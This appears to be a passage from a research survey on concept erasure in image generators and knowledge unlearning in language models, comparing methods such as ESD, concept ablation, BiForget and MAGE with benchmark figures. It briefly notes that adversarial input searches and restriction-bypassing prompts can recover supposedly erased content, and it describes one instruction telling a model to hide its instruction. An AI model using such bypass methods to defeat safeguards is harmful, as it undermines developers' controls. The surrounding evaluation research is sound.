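ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other, which will become the edited model, starts to draw the concept from its name. At a random point the program stops and gives the unfinished picture to the frozen copy, which predicts the noise in it twice, once with the name as a caption and once without a caption. The difference between the two predictions is what the name adds. The program then trains the edited copy to go the opposite way. Write N(x, c) for the frozen copy's prediction for the noisy picture x with the caption c, and N(x) for its prediction without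 one. When the edited copy sees x with the caption c, it should predict

N(x) − η[N(x, c) − N(x)],

where η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one value in the picture, the frozen copy predicts 0.5 without a caption and 0.7 with the caption "Eiffel Tower". The name adds 0.2, so with η = 1 the edited copy learns to predict 0.3. With η = 3 it learns to predict −0.1. Gandikota and colleagues train for 1,000 steps.

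They derive this rule from a statement about probabilities. The edited model should generate a picture x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η,

where P(x) is the original model's probability of generating x and P(c | x) is the probability, according to the same model, that the caption c fits x. The better the name fits a picture, the less likely that picture becomes. P(c | x) therefore serves as the presence criterion, and nobody outside the model has checked it. ESD erases whatever the model associates with the name, which may be more or less than the requester had in mind.

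Erasing a concept can remove some of its features and leave the rest. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building. Parachutes lost their ribs but often remained parachutes. An image classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's pictures and in 54.2% after the erasure. For French horns, the figure fell from 99.6% to 0.4%. Church buildings probably survived because the word "church" adds crosses to a picture more distinctly than it adds walls and a roof, which many other words also produce.

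The choice of which parameters to train in ESD also sets the query scope, including whether an indirect prompt such as "the iron tower in Paris" still works. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture, and it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u trains the other layers and weakens the style whether or not his name appears, but it also changes pictures in the styles of other artists. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a model may draw even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

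The strength η sets the trade-off between erasing the target concept and preserving others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with η = 1, they removed 83% of cases, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. With η = 10, they removed 92%, and accuracy fell by 34%.

### Naming a replacement

ESD specifies which concept the model should move away from but not what it should generate instead. *All but One* (2023) notes that ESD tends to turn an erased concept into something completely unrelated. In concept ablation, the method Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues describe in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), the user must supply an anchor concept to replace the target. The anchor should be similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. Kumari and colleagues replaced the internet-famous Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy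 with "dog", the clownfish Nemo with "fish" and the *Star Wars* character R2D2 with "robot".

For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model. They then made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". During training, the model receives a noisy cat picture with each version of the prompt, and the program reduces

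‖N′(x, "photo of a cat") − N′(x, "photo of a Grumpy Cat")‖,

the distance between the two noise predictions, where N′ is the model in training. The program holds the first prediction fixed at each step, so that Grumpy Cat moves towards cats and not the other way round. Because the word "cat" is part of the name, Kumari and colleagues also keep training the model on ordinary cats. The procedure takes about five minutes.

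The same method can suppress a specific training sample. For each of eight images that Stable Diffusion had memorised, Kumari and colleagues used the original caption as the target and reworded captions as the anchor. On average, close copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3% of the pictures generated from the captions. The target here is a list of prompts, and the method uses no forget set.

A list of prompts doesn't cover every way to request a concept. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the model still produced his most famous picture for the prompt "starry night painting". They could fix this by adding that phrase as another target, but only because they had noticed the problem. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to cover such missing prompts automatically in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*. They train a second network to classify whether the model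 was working from a target prompt or an anchor prompt, and train the model until that network can no longer distinguish the two. They report that erasing "Van Gogh" this way also removed *Starry Night*, and that erasing "dog" removed huskies, although neither was in the training prompts.

Wu and colleagues count both the husky and "starry night" cases as successes, but they differ. A husky is a dog by definition, so a model that still draws huskies has not unlearned dogs. "Starry night" is the title of a painting but also an ordinary description of the sky, so a user who asks for a starry night over a desert is not asking for Van Gogh. If erasure spreads to everything the model strongly associates with a name, those associations determine what is erased, and the developer does not know the extent until afterwards.

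### What the user sees instead

Fuchi and Takagi compared what different methods produce in place of the Eiffel Tower. ESD produced unrelated pictures. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new parameters by formula instead of training, produced a cityscape when its anchor was "Paris". Their own method produced another tower. It trains the text encoder on four pictures of the target, increasing the error instead of reducing it, and stops after about eight seconds, before the prompt's meaning has changed much. With this method, nobody chooses the replacement, which is whatever concept lies nearby in the model.

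UCE, ESD and Fuchi and Takagi's method all removed the Eiffel Tower, but a common measure ranks them misleadingly. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can score how well a picture fits the words "Eiffel Tower", and many studies count a low score as good erasure. The original model scored 0.256, UCE 0.213, Fuchi and Takagi's method 0.212 and ESD 0.111. ESD scored lowest because its pictures were irrelevant to the prompt. A different tower still fits the words a little, so a method that produces this sensible replacement scores higher and is judged less effective. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that CLIP scores are unsuitable for judging erasure, which seems right when researchers use them alone.

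An anchor can also be too close to the target. When Fuchi and Takagi used UCE to replace Monet's style with "impressionism", a category that includes it, the results looked much like the original model's pictures, and they doubted that UCE had removed the style. The same could happen with "famous tower in Paris" as the anchor for the Eiffel Tower.

Other methods use an anchor with as little content as possible. *TRACE* (2025) replaces the target with a neutral token, either a meaningless special token or an existing word far from the target. The method in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) can replace "English springer" with either "dog" or an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single fixed anchor works poorly because it doesn't account for how erasing one concept affects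 others. Its method picks an anchor for each target to limit those side effects.

Unlike Kumari and colleagues, methods that select an anchor automatically look for the one that does least harm to other concepts. That anchor may not produce the picture a user should get. In one test, Kumari and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat with either "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae" (the cat family) and found that both worked well. Both did suppress Grumpy Cat, but someone who typed "Grumpy Cat" would get a particular breed in one case and possibly a lion in the other.

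The anchor also affects whether users notice that anything is missing. An irrelevant picture is useless but makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. Someone who has never been to Paris might mistake a convincing iron tower for the Eiffel Tower. Developers could avoid this by telling the user that the model will not draw the subject, but that requires checking the prompt outside the image model.

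### Cutting the link between a word and a picture

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as an abstract term for "an intuited object of thought". In images, this includes people, objects, styles, poses, behaviour and the relations between objects. The definition is too broad to determine whether a given image contains a concept. The paper defines concept forgetting more precisely, as separating the prompts for a concept from its visual content. It contrasts this with machine unlearning, which it takes to mean deleting particular data.

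Their method follows from that definition. In the cross-attention layers, each word of a prompt has an attention map, which records how strongly the word influences each part of the picture. The program gives the model noisy reference images of the target with a prompt that names it, adds up the squares of the values in the target word's attention maps, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. As few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, can be enough. The name then has little effect on the picture, and the rest of the prompt determines what appears. No anchor is necessary, so nobody chooses what replaces the target here either.

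Some targets have no usable name. The text encoder may not recognize a private individual's name, or a client may be able to show a design but not describe it. For these cases, Zhang and colleagues first use textual inversion, which finds an artificial "word" that makes the model produce pictures like the reference images, and then erase that word. They find that this step can also identify a target more precisely even when it has a name.

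Under this definition, a model has forgotten the Eiffel Tower once the words "Eiffel Tower" no longer make it draw the tower, even if another input still could. This aim is modest, but it describes many methods more accurately than "removing a concept from the model" does.

### Specifying a target with pictures or internal features

A name is a narrow way to describe a concept, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for attending to the named target without considering related concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a word such as "church" and uses the language model GPT-5 to expand it into phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". The text encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and each training step uses a different weighted average of these lists. The weights are positive and add up to one, so every average lies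 between the phrases. GPT-5's phrases therefore in effect set the query scope. They cover many ways of asking for a church, but nothing in the method extends that coverage to a wooden chapel if none of the phrases resembles one.

Li and colleagues add reference pictures, which bring a different risk. A picture of a gun also contains a hand, a pose and a dark metal object, and a model that learns to avoid all of these may stop drawing cameras properly. They process the pictures at several scales to help separate the concept from things that look similar. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a comparable problem with broad text targets such as "unsafe content". The signal from such a target mixes so many things that weak steering leaves the concept in place, while strong steering damages harmless parts of the picture.

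Pairs of images can specify a concept more exactly. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair an image that contains the target with a copy edited to remove only the target. To remove the singer Taylor Swift, they made 50 pairs in which a synthetic face replaces hers and the pose, clothing and background stay the same. They then add noise to the original image and train the model to recover the edited one, both with and without the caption. Training without a caption is meant to change what the model can draw as well as how it responds to a name.

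For the Eiffel Tower, each pair could contain a view of Paris with the tower and the same view with only sky behind the rooftops. The pairs would show what the developer decided about skylines and drawings, since the set would either include each type of picture or leave it out. They also specify the replacement for each image, so a developer could put a plain mast in a close-up and leave the horizon empty in a distant view. The developer chooses and edits examples instead of choosing words, but must still decide what to put in place of the tower when it fills the frame.

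*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) specifies the target as a set of features inside the network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can damage all of them. Xiahou and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal activity down into features that more often correspond to one recognisable thing. They run prompts that contain the target, find the features most closely connected with it and calculate what one part of the model would have produced if those features had been weaker. They then train that part to produce this output by itself. On the image generator SDXL-Turbo, the rate of successful forgetting was on average 36 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

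Selecting features allows a finer edit, but someone still has to define the concept by choosing the prompts used to find those features. If every prompt asks for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower by day, the selected features might represent iron lattices and miss the lights at night. Researchers can inspect the features, which is an advantage over ESD, but they need to know in advance what the features should include.

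### When the label and the concept differ

A requester usually supplies a few examples or a label, and either can fail to match the intended concept. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, studied this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. The forget set always consisted of pictures labelled "boy" and "girl", but the intended target and the categories the model had learned varied.

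| Intended target | Classes the model learned | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls | Narrow, such as "boy" | None beyond ordinary unlearning |
| All people | Narrow, such as "boy" | Pictures of adults and babies stay in the model |
| Boys and girls | Broad, such as "people" | Forgetting children also damages the recognition of adults |
| All people | Broad, such as "people" | The examples represent only part of the target |

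Two standard methods, gradient ascent and further training on the remaining data, came close to a retrained model in the first case but not in the others. When the target was all people, the examples of boys and girls did not represent the rest of the target well enough. When the model had learned only the broad category, its internal representations of children and adults were so similar that it was hard to change one without changing the other.

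Zhu and colleagues use this similarity to find the missing examples. They start to unlearn the pictures of boys and girls and watch which other pictures the model begins to get wrong. The pictures most affected are probably part of the same concept, so the program leaves them out of the data it tries to preserve. When the model learned narrow classes and the target was all people, the method also has to be told how many of the remaining classes belong to the target, so someone must supply part of the definition in advance.

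These experiments used classifiers with fixed lists of labels, so the figures may not carry over to image generators. The mismatch surely does, because captions are much less orderly than class labels. Example images can mislead, since a photographer's pictures of the Eiffel Tower might all be daytime views from the same park. Names can mislead too. Zhang and colleagues warn that deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" from a model's vocabulary could also stop it from drawing Bill Clinton.

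### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Even a perfectly specified target leaves open whether the model should lose the ability to draw the concept or only stop drawing it. Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt no longer steers the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but pictures of it have become so improbable that the model produces something similar instead.

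Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion. With every method, a classifier found the target in fewer than 5% of the pictures generated from its name. They then searched automatically for inputs that would bring the target back. With these inputs, the classifier found it in 71% of pictures from the UCE model and 66% from ESD-x, but in only 6% from STEREO and under 1% from gradient ascent. These results contradict Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the model's parameters.

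As Lu and colleagues made the erasure stronger, gradient ascent tended to produce one consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD produced varied images. This also fits their distinction between destroying a concept and avoiding it, although they accept that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too. The methods that destroyed more also did more damage to unrelated concepts.

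The two categories overlap in practice. The Task Vector method resisted the search for inputs about as well as STEREO did, yet a model edited with it could fill in a recognisable missing piece of *Starry Night* from the rest of the painting. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge remains. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared the edited models with one that had never seen the concept. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the completion comes from memory and how much from the visible part of the picture.

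Whether avoidance is enough depends on what Feng and colleagues call the query scope. A model that avoids the Eiffel Tower can meet any tolerance if the scope contains only prompts that people would naturally type, but it will probably fail if the scope also includes half-finished pictures and inputs found by automatic search. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can limit what users submit, so the narrower scope may be reasonable. If the company publishes the model's parameters, however, users can try any input or train the concept back in, and Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

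## How is knowledge specified as a target in a language model?

Knowledge in a language model is harder to mark out than the subject of a picture. A person can look at a picture and decide whether it shows the Eiffel Tower, but a language model may have learned the tower's height, builder, opening date and hundreds of other facts, and it can state each of them in many different ways. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may also come from training records that nobody can identify. In that case, an unlearning request can't rely on a list of data and has to describe the target and its scope.

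### From a passage to a fictional world

Researchers often test unlearning on the Harry Potter books, which contain targets of many sizes. The smallest is a passage, such as a paragraph that the publisher doesn't want the model to reproduce. A fact is more abstract because many sentences can express it. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ron Weasley, brother of, Ginny Weasley).

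*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines a fact as forgotten when the model is as uncertain about its object as a model trained without that fact would be. In the paper's example, the fact is that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and the object is "Rantzau." A model that confidently names another town does not meet this definition, even though it makes "Rantzau" improbable, because it is less uncertain than a model that never learned the answer.

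An entity is a person, place or character together with the facts about it. *FAME* (2025) contrasts entity-level forgetting, which removes everything about a person, with requests to remove particular facts and keep the rest. For example, someone might want a model to forget only their contact details or employment history. *Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Miura and colleagues, 2024) proposed defining such targets through a knowledge graph, a network in which entities are points and relations are the links between them. A fictional world is a larger target, with hundreds of entities along with plots, invented words and perhaps a way of telling stories.

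### Real and ideal forget sets

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces these sizes to two and defines both formally. Domain-level forgetting removes the knowledge that belongs to a coherent subject, such as the Harry Potter universe, while instance-level forgetting removes specific statements, such as "Ron is 16 years old."

Each kind has a real and an ideal forget set. Let D be the training data and φ (phi) a function that assigns every text to a domain. The real forget set for Harry Potter is

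D_real = {x ∈ D : φ(x) = Harry Potter},

which means all the training texts that φ assigns to Harry Potter. The ideal forget set is

D_ideal = D_real ∪ {x′ ∉ D : x′ ~ x for some x in D_real},

where x′ ~ x means that the two texts carry the same information. It therefore adds every rewording that the training data happens not to contain. For an instance, the real set contains only training texts identical to the statement, and the ideal set adds its variants.

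Xu and colleagues regard the ideal set as the target but accept that retraining without the real set is the most feasible standard for judging success. A model can meet that standard without forgetting the whole target, because a retrained model will still know Ron's age if other training texts give it in different words.

The domain definition depends mostly on the function φ, which assigns each text to a single domain. Defining φ involves the same difficulty as deciding which pictures count as lighthouses. For example, φ must assign one domain to a newspaper report on a lawsuit over Harry Potter merchandise, or to an essay that compares the books with Tolkien's.

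The relation "carries the same information" is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues give paraphrases and logical entailments as examples, but paraphrases imply each other, while entailment usually holds in only one direction. "Ron is 16" implies that Ron is a teenager, but not the reverse. If the target includes everything that "Ron is 16" implies, the model also has to forget that he is a teenager.

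### Facts that imply other facts

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That sentence doesn't mention Paris, but a model can combine it with the fact that the tower is in Paris and recover the forgotten fact. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of the two facts, although neither was part of the original request. Other facts give weaker evidence. For example, the French parliament meets in Paris, which makes Paris very likely to be the capital but doesn't prove it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) allows for uncertainty by giving each fact a score for the model's confidence in it.

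*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a strict definition. Let K be the facts that the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed and R a set of rules, such as "two people with the same father are siblings". The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that the rules can derive from them. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

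If the model has lost k but k can still be derived using the rules in R, the unlearning is superficial. Whether unlearning counts as deep depends on which rules R contains. With no rules, every successful deletion counts as deep, and each added rule may require the developer to delete more.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the extra deletions to a minimum. In its example, the fact to be forgotten is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be deduced from facts about their parents, Arthur and Molly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Either parent is enough to connect the two children, so the developer has to remove one fact about Arthur and one about Molly. The method looks for the set of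 facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every connection, known as a minimum cut. Here that set is the two facts about Ginny, which total 1.3, so the model would lose the facts about Ginny's parents and keep those about Ron's.

They tested the method on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths, which are chains of other facts from which a model could work out the target fact. The table gives results for one of their five unlearning methods, which makes the target answers less probable while continuing to train on data the model should keep. The first score runs from 0, when the supporting paths are as strong as in the original model, to 1, when every path is broken. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change.

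| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: paths broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: paths broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke almost as many paths as removing all the supporting facts and did far less damage. On Gemma, it left many paths intact, while removing all the supporting facts reduced the model's accuracy on nearby facts to roughly chance. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average path score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

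The cut removes the facts for which the model's confidence is lowest, which may not be the ones that matter least to its users. Yoon and colleagues object more generally that specifying targets with graphs and rules still requires someone to choose which relations count and how far to follow them.

### How much belongs to Stephen King?

Entities have the same problem on a larger scale. Stephen King's life, his books and their adaptations can't be cleanly separated when a model is asked to forget him. Stanley Kubrick directed the film *The Shining*, but its plot comes from King's novel, so a summary of the film gives away much of the book. A model could also forget that King wrote the novel and still be able to retell it.

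*Cortex* (2026) specifies the target by listing names in an instruction. As a comparison for methods that change the parameters, it tells a language model to behave as if it had never heard of Stephen King, Confucius, Bruce Lee and six other people. The instruction also covers "their works, quotes, life events, or anything directly related to them". If a broader question would naturally lead to one of the names, the model has to leave it out, so a list of best-selling horror writers would not include King. The model must also hide that it has been given this instruction.

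This is close to the widest possible reading, and it still doesn't define "directly related". The same wording also covers much more knowledge for some people than for others. It covers a career and a family for the singer Marie Osmond, but could cover much of the history of Chinese philosophy for Confucius.

The request must specify what the model should output instead, as an anchor concept does for an image model. *Cortex* requires a plain statement of ignorance. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) is more permissive. It instructs the language model that grades the answers to accept those that deny the subject exists or invent information about it, provided they are fluent and relevant. A model could meet this standard by making up a new biography for King.

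### An early attempt on Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes one of the first attempts to remove a whole fictional world from a language model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to replace what it knew about the Harry Potter books. They tested it on 300 prompts, which they assembled with the help of GPT-4. Some gave part of a scene to continue, such as "When Harry returned to class, he observed his best friends," and others asked for a story in the style of the books. GPT-4 was unreliable at judging the results, so the researchers also inspected them by hand. According to a follow-up paper, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), the trained model's score for familiarity with Harry Potter was 77% lower than the original's.

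These prompts mostly asked the model to continue a text, and later researchers tried other ways of reaching the same knowledge. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, then selected 103 on which the original and edited models gave similar scores on a test for whether a text was in the training data. The edited model answered some of these correctly, so it had not completely lost the knowledge. *Eight Methods* added hints about the books, prompts designed to get around restrictions, and further training on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three novels. Yoon and colleagues count *Eight Methods* among several studies in which rewording a question, translating it, or using prompts that get around restrictions often brought back supposedly forgotten content.

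### What TOFU, MUSE and RWKU measure

The three best-known benchmarks for forgetting facts, texts and people each avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a particular kind of target. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) doubted that forgetting someone as widely discussed as a former US president had a clear meaning. To imitate the case of a private individual who appears in a single article, they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 200 authors and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them and can train a reference model on the remaining authors alone.

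TOFU measures forgetting with the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favors the correct answer. A statistical test then compares the ratios for all the questions with those from the reference model. The resulting score, forget quality, is high when the two sets of ratios are hard to tell apart. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective by this measure.

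MUSE uses real texts, including the Harry Potter books, and checks whether the model can still reproduce passages, answer questions about their content or reveal that they were in its training data. RWKU starts from the names of famous people, without any training documents. The model writes text about each person and then has to unlearn the person from that text. Many of the test questions come from Wikipedia. RWKU also tests knowledge of closely related subjects.

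| Benchmark | Target | Comparison with a retrained model | What a good forgetting score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Question and answer pairs about invented authors | Yes | The model resembles one that never saw those pairs |
| MUSE | The text of particular documents | For privacy, but not directly for passages and knowledge | The model reproduces little of the text and answers few questions about it |
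| RWKU | A famous person, given by name | No | The model rarely gives correct answers about the person, even under pressure |

A method can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another without contradiction. Yoon and colleagues classify RWKU as a test of suppression for this reason, along with WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge.

TOFU controls its data by using invented authors, but an invented author has no film adaptations, critics or biographers, so the benchmark doesn't cover the questions that make Stephen King a difficult target. Researchers also disagree about the size of TOFU's target. *FAME* treats TOFU as mainly an entity-level test, because the model must forget everything about an author, while Xu and colleagues use it for instance-level forgetting, because the target is a list of statements. Both descriptions fit. *FAME* adds that TOFU can't test whether a model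 can forget one fact about a person and keep the others, because its questions overlap too much.

### Asking the model what it knows

A forget set written by people may miss much of a model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues therefore propose BiForget, which has the model generate its own forget set. When the target is a domain, the model first lists relevant characters and concepts, then answers prompts about each of them. BiForget discards answers that fall outside the domain and stops when new ones add almost no variety. It then uses 1,000 prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions, and generates question and answer pairs to find those the model seems to have memorised. When the target is an instance, the model only rewords each statement.

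For Harry Potter, this produced 4,122 chunks of text, about half as many as the books contain. Xu and colleagues rate the set as more varied and more relevant than the books. They measure relevance by how close the text's embedding is to that of the domain's name, so sentences that mention Harry Potter probably score higher than sentences from the novels that don't.

They then used both sets for unlearning and scored the results with MUSE's measures. Utility is the model's performance on the data it should keep. The first two methods penalise moving away from the original model's behaviour.

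| Method | Forget set | Reproducing passages | Answering questions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | Books | 11.2 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| | BiForget | 11.1 | 14.8 | 20.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation with penalty | Books | 11.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| | BiForget | 11.4 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| OBLIVIATE | Books | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| | BiForget | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 |

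BiForget preserved more utility than the books, but the best result was still 72% below the retrained model. Every method lowered the question score well below the retrained model's 28.9, so by that standard they all forgot too much. Part of BiForget's advantage may come from its smaller size. A third, textbook-style forget set contained 20,806 chunks and gave the lowest utility with all three methods, so the damage grew with the amount of text to forget.

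The gain was clearest for instances. When OBLIVIATE unlearned two TOFU authors from BiForget's rewordings instead of the original questions, its forget quality rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with no loss of utility. The other four methods gained between 0.02 and 0.13.

### When the request is only a name

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a person who wants a model to forget them but can't see what it has learned. Their request may leave out facts the model has learned or include facts it never learned. To measure the effect of each mistake, the researchers trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors.

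One request named only five of the ten facts. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of a correct answer on those five had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31. On the five omitted facts it was 0.62, slightly below the 0.66 for authors not targeted for removal. Unlearning some facts about a person therefore affected the other facts about that person little more than it affected facts about other authors.

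A second request added five facts that the model had never learned. The model forgot the requested facts hardly any better, but the figure for the other authors fell to 0.41. There was nothing to erase for the added facts, so the training damaged the model's knowledge more generally.

Their remedy, CONFS, needs only the person's name. It prompts the model for information about the person, uses GPT-4o to break the answers into single facts, and then prompts for details, such as the publication date of a book mentioned in an answer. It drops any claim that the model doesn't repeat consistently. With gradient ascent on TOFU, the resulting forget set led to about as much forgetting as one made with RWKU's method, while the probability of correct answers about other authors was 0.62 instead of 0.37.

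CONFS keeps false claims that the model makes consistently, because users would see those too. Its target is therefore what the model says about a person, whether or not the model learned it from a document. Even so, the model had never learned 54% of the facts that CONFS collected on TOFU, compared with 68% for the RWKU approach.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, also start from a person's name, sometimes with a short description to avoid confusion. They argue that submitting a full list of private facts creates a new risk of leaks, and that a developer can check a name more easily than a long file. Their system, MAGE, prompts the model about the person many times and keeps the names and events that come up often. It then prompts the model about each of those and builds a graph of what the model associates with the person.

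MAGE then turns the links into questions whose answer is the person's name. For Taylor Swift, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. To limit the target, MAGE also writes questions about neighbours, such as one whose answer is Ed Sheeran, and puts them in a set that the model should still be able to answer.

The boundary between the target and neighbouring knowledge didn't hold well. With negative preference optimisation on RWKU, the score on questions about the target fell from 0.68 to 0.33, but the score for neighbouring knowledge also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. With RWKU's own forget text, the neighbouring score fell only to 0.65, but the target score barely fell either, to 0.64. It is evidently easier to find what a model associates with a name than to decide which of those associations belong to the person.

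### Explaining the scope to the model

Another approach is to teach the model the limits of what it should unlearn. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, define the scope of a text as all the texts that express the same unit of knowledge for the task at hand. In their example of unlearning with training examples that didn't convey this scope, a model answered an English question about bacterial secretion systems with meaningless symbols but gave the information when asked in Spanish.

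Liao and colleagues use a more capable reasoning model to write, for each item in the forget set, an explanation of why it falls within the scope of unlearning and a suitable refusal. They train the model being edited on these explanations so that it can judge questions it hasn't seen, and they use a form of gradient ascent to weaken the original knowledge. They report that on WMDP this method removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest than earlier methods did.

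An advantage of written explanations is that a person can read them and object to a particular boundary. However, a model must keep some knowledge of a subject to recognise and refuse it, as a filter for Spiderman does, so this part of the method is closer to suppression than to removal.

### Choosing the grain inside the model

Developers face a similar choice of scope when they edit a model's internal features. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which others have used to find concepts in image models. It treats each author in TOFU as a separate concept, because the authors to forget and the authors to keep come from the same generator and share a style and a question format. If the whole forget set counted as one concept, the autoencoder would probably pick out that shared format.

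A single author accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activity. In one model, the three strongest patterns in the background data carried about 329 times as much variation as the three strongest patterns left in the forget data once that background was removed. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce as much of the activity as possible, and representing the author would barely improve that reproduction.

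To make the trace stand out, Zehavi and colleagues reword the text about each author in several ways while keeping names, dates, titles and relations fixed. The autoencoder learns features that stay similar across these versions and differ from those of the data to be kept. The system then selects the features that are much more active for the author than for the background and subtracts them whenever they appear, without changing the model's parameters. They report much better results than with a standard autoencoder, and results comparable to those of methods that change the parameters. The details kept fixed during rewording define the author, so a writer known more for phrasing than for dates and titles would need a different list.

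## What else is lost when a concept is erased, and what remains of it?

A developer who erases "cat" from an image model usually wants kittens to disappear too and tigers to stay. But the model may still draw kittens afterward, or it may also lose the ability to draw tigers, which is over-erasure. To measure these errors, researchers list concepts related to the target and decide which should disappear and which should stay (the preservation scope). They then erase the target and check which of the listed concepts the model can still draw.

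### Cats, kittens and tigers

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) present EraseBench, a benchmark covering more than 100 concepts. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated ten pictures from each of more than ten prompts per concept, and classified the pictures with CLIP.

The table shows what happened to "cat" under a mild method, UCE, and a strong one, Receler. Receler adds small "eraser" layers to the network and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the animal or object in the prompt.

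| Prompt | Intended result | Original model | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Disappears | 100 | 47 | 5 |
| Kitten | Disappears | 100 | 73 | 2 |
| Tabby | Disappears | 99 | 56 | 5 |
| Lynx | Stays | 94 | 69 | 12 |
| Tiger | Stays | 100 | 90 | 27 |
| House | Stays | 100 | 100 | 100 |

UCE left cats in almost half of the pictures. It reduced both kittens and lynxes by about 27% from their original level, although only the kittens should have disappeared. Receler removed nearly all the kittens and tabbies, but it also removed most of the lynxes and tigers. AdvUnlearn cut cats and tabbies to 19%, but it made both errors, leaving kittens at 87% and reducing lynxes to 74%.

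"Cat" is an unusually bad case for Receler. Across ten animals, Receler reduced the average for lookalikes from 85% to 65%, while UCE reduced it only to 83%. The tradeoff is that UCE left 42% of the targets and 68% of their synonyms and subtypes. The outcome also depends on the pairing of method and target. When ESD erased "goldfish", goldfish dropped from 99% to 8% and clownfish stayed at 97%. Receler removed goldfish slightly more thoroughly, but clownfish fell from 100% to 19%.

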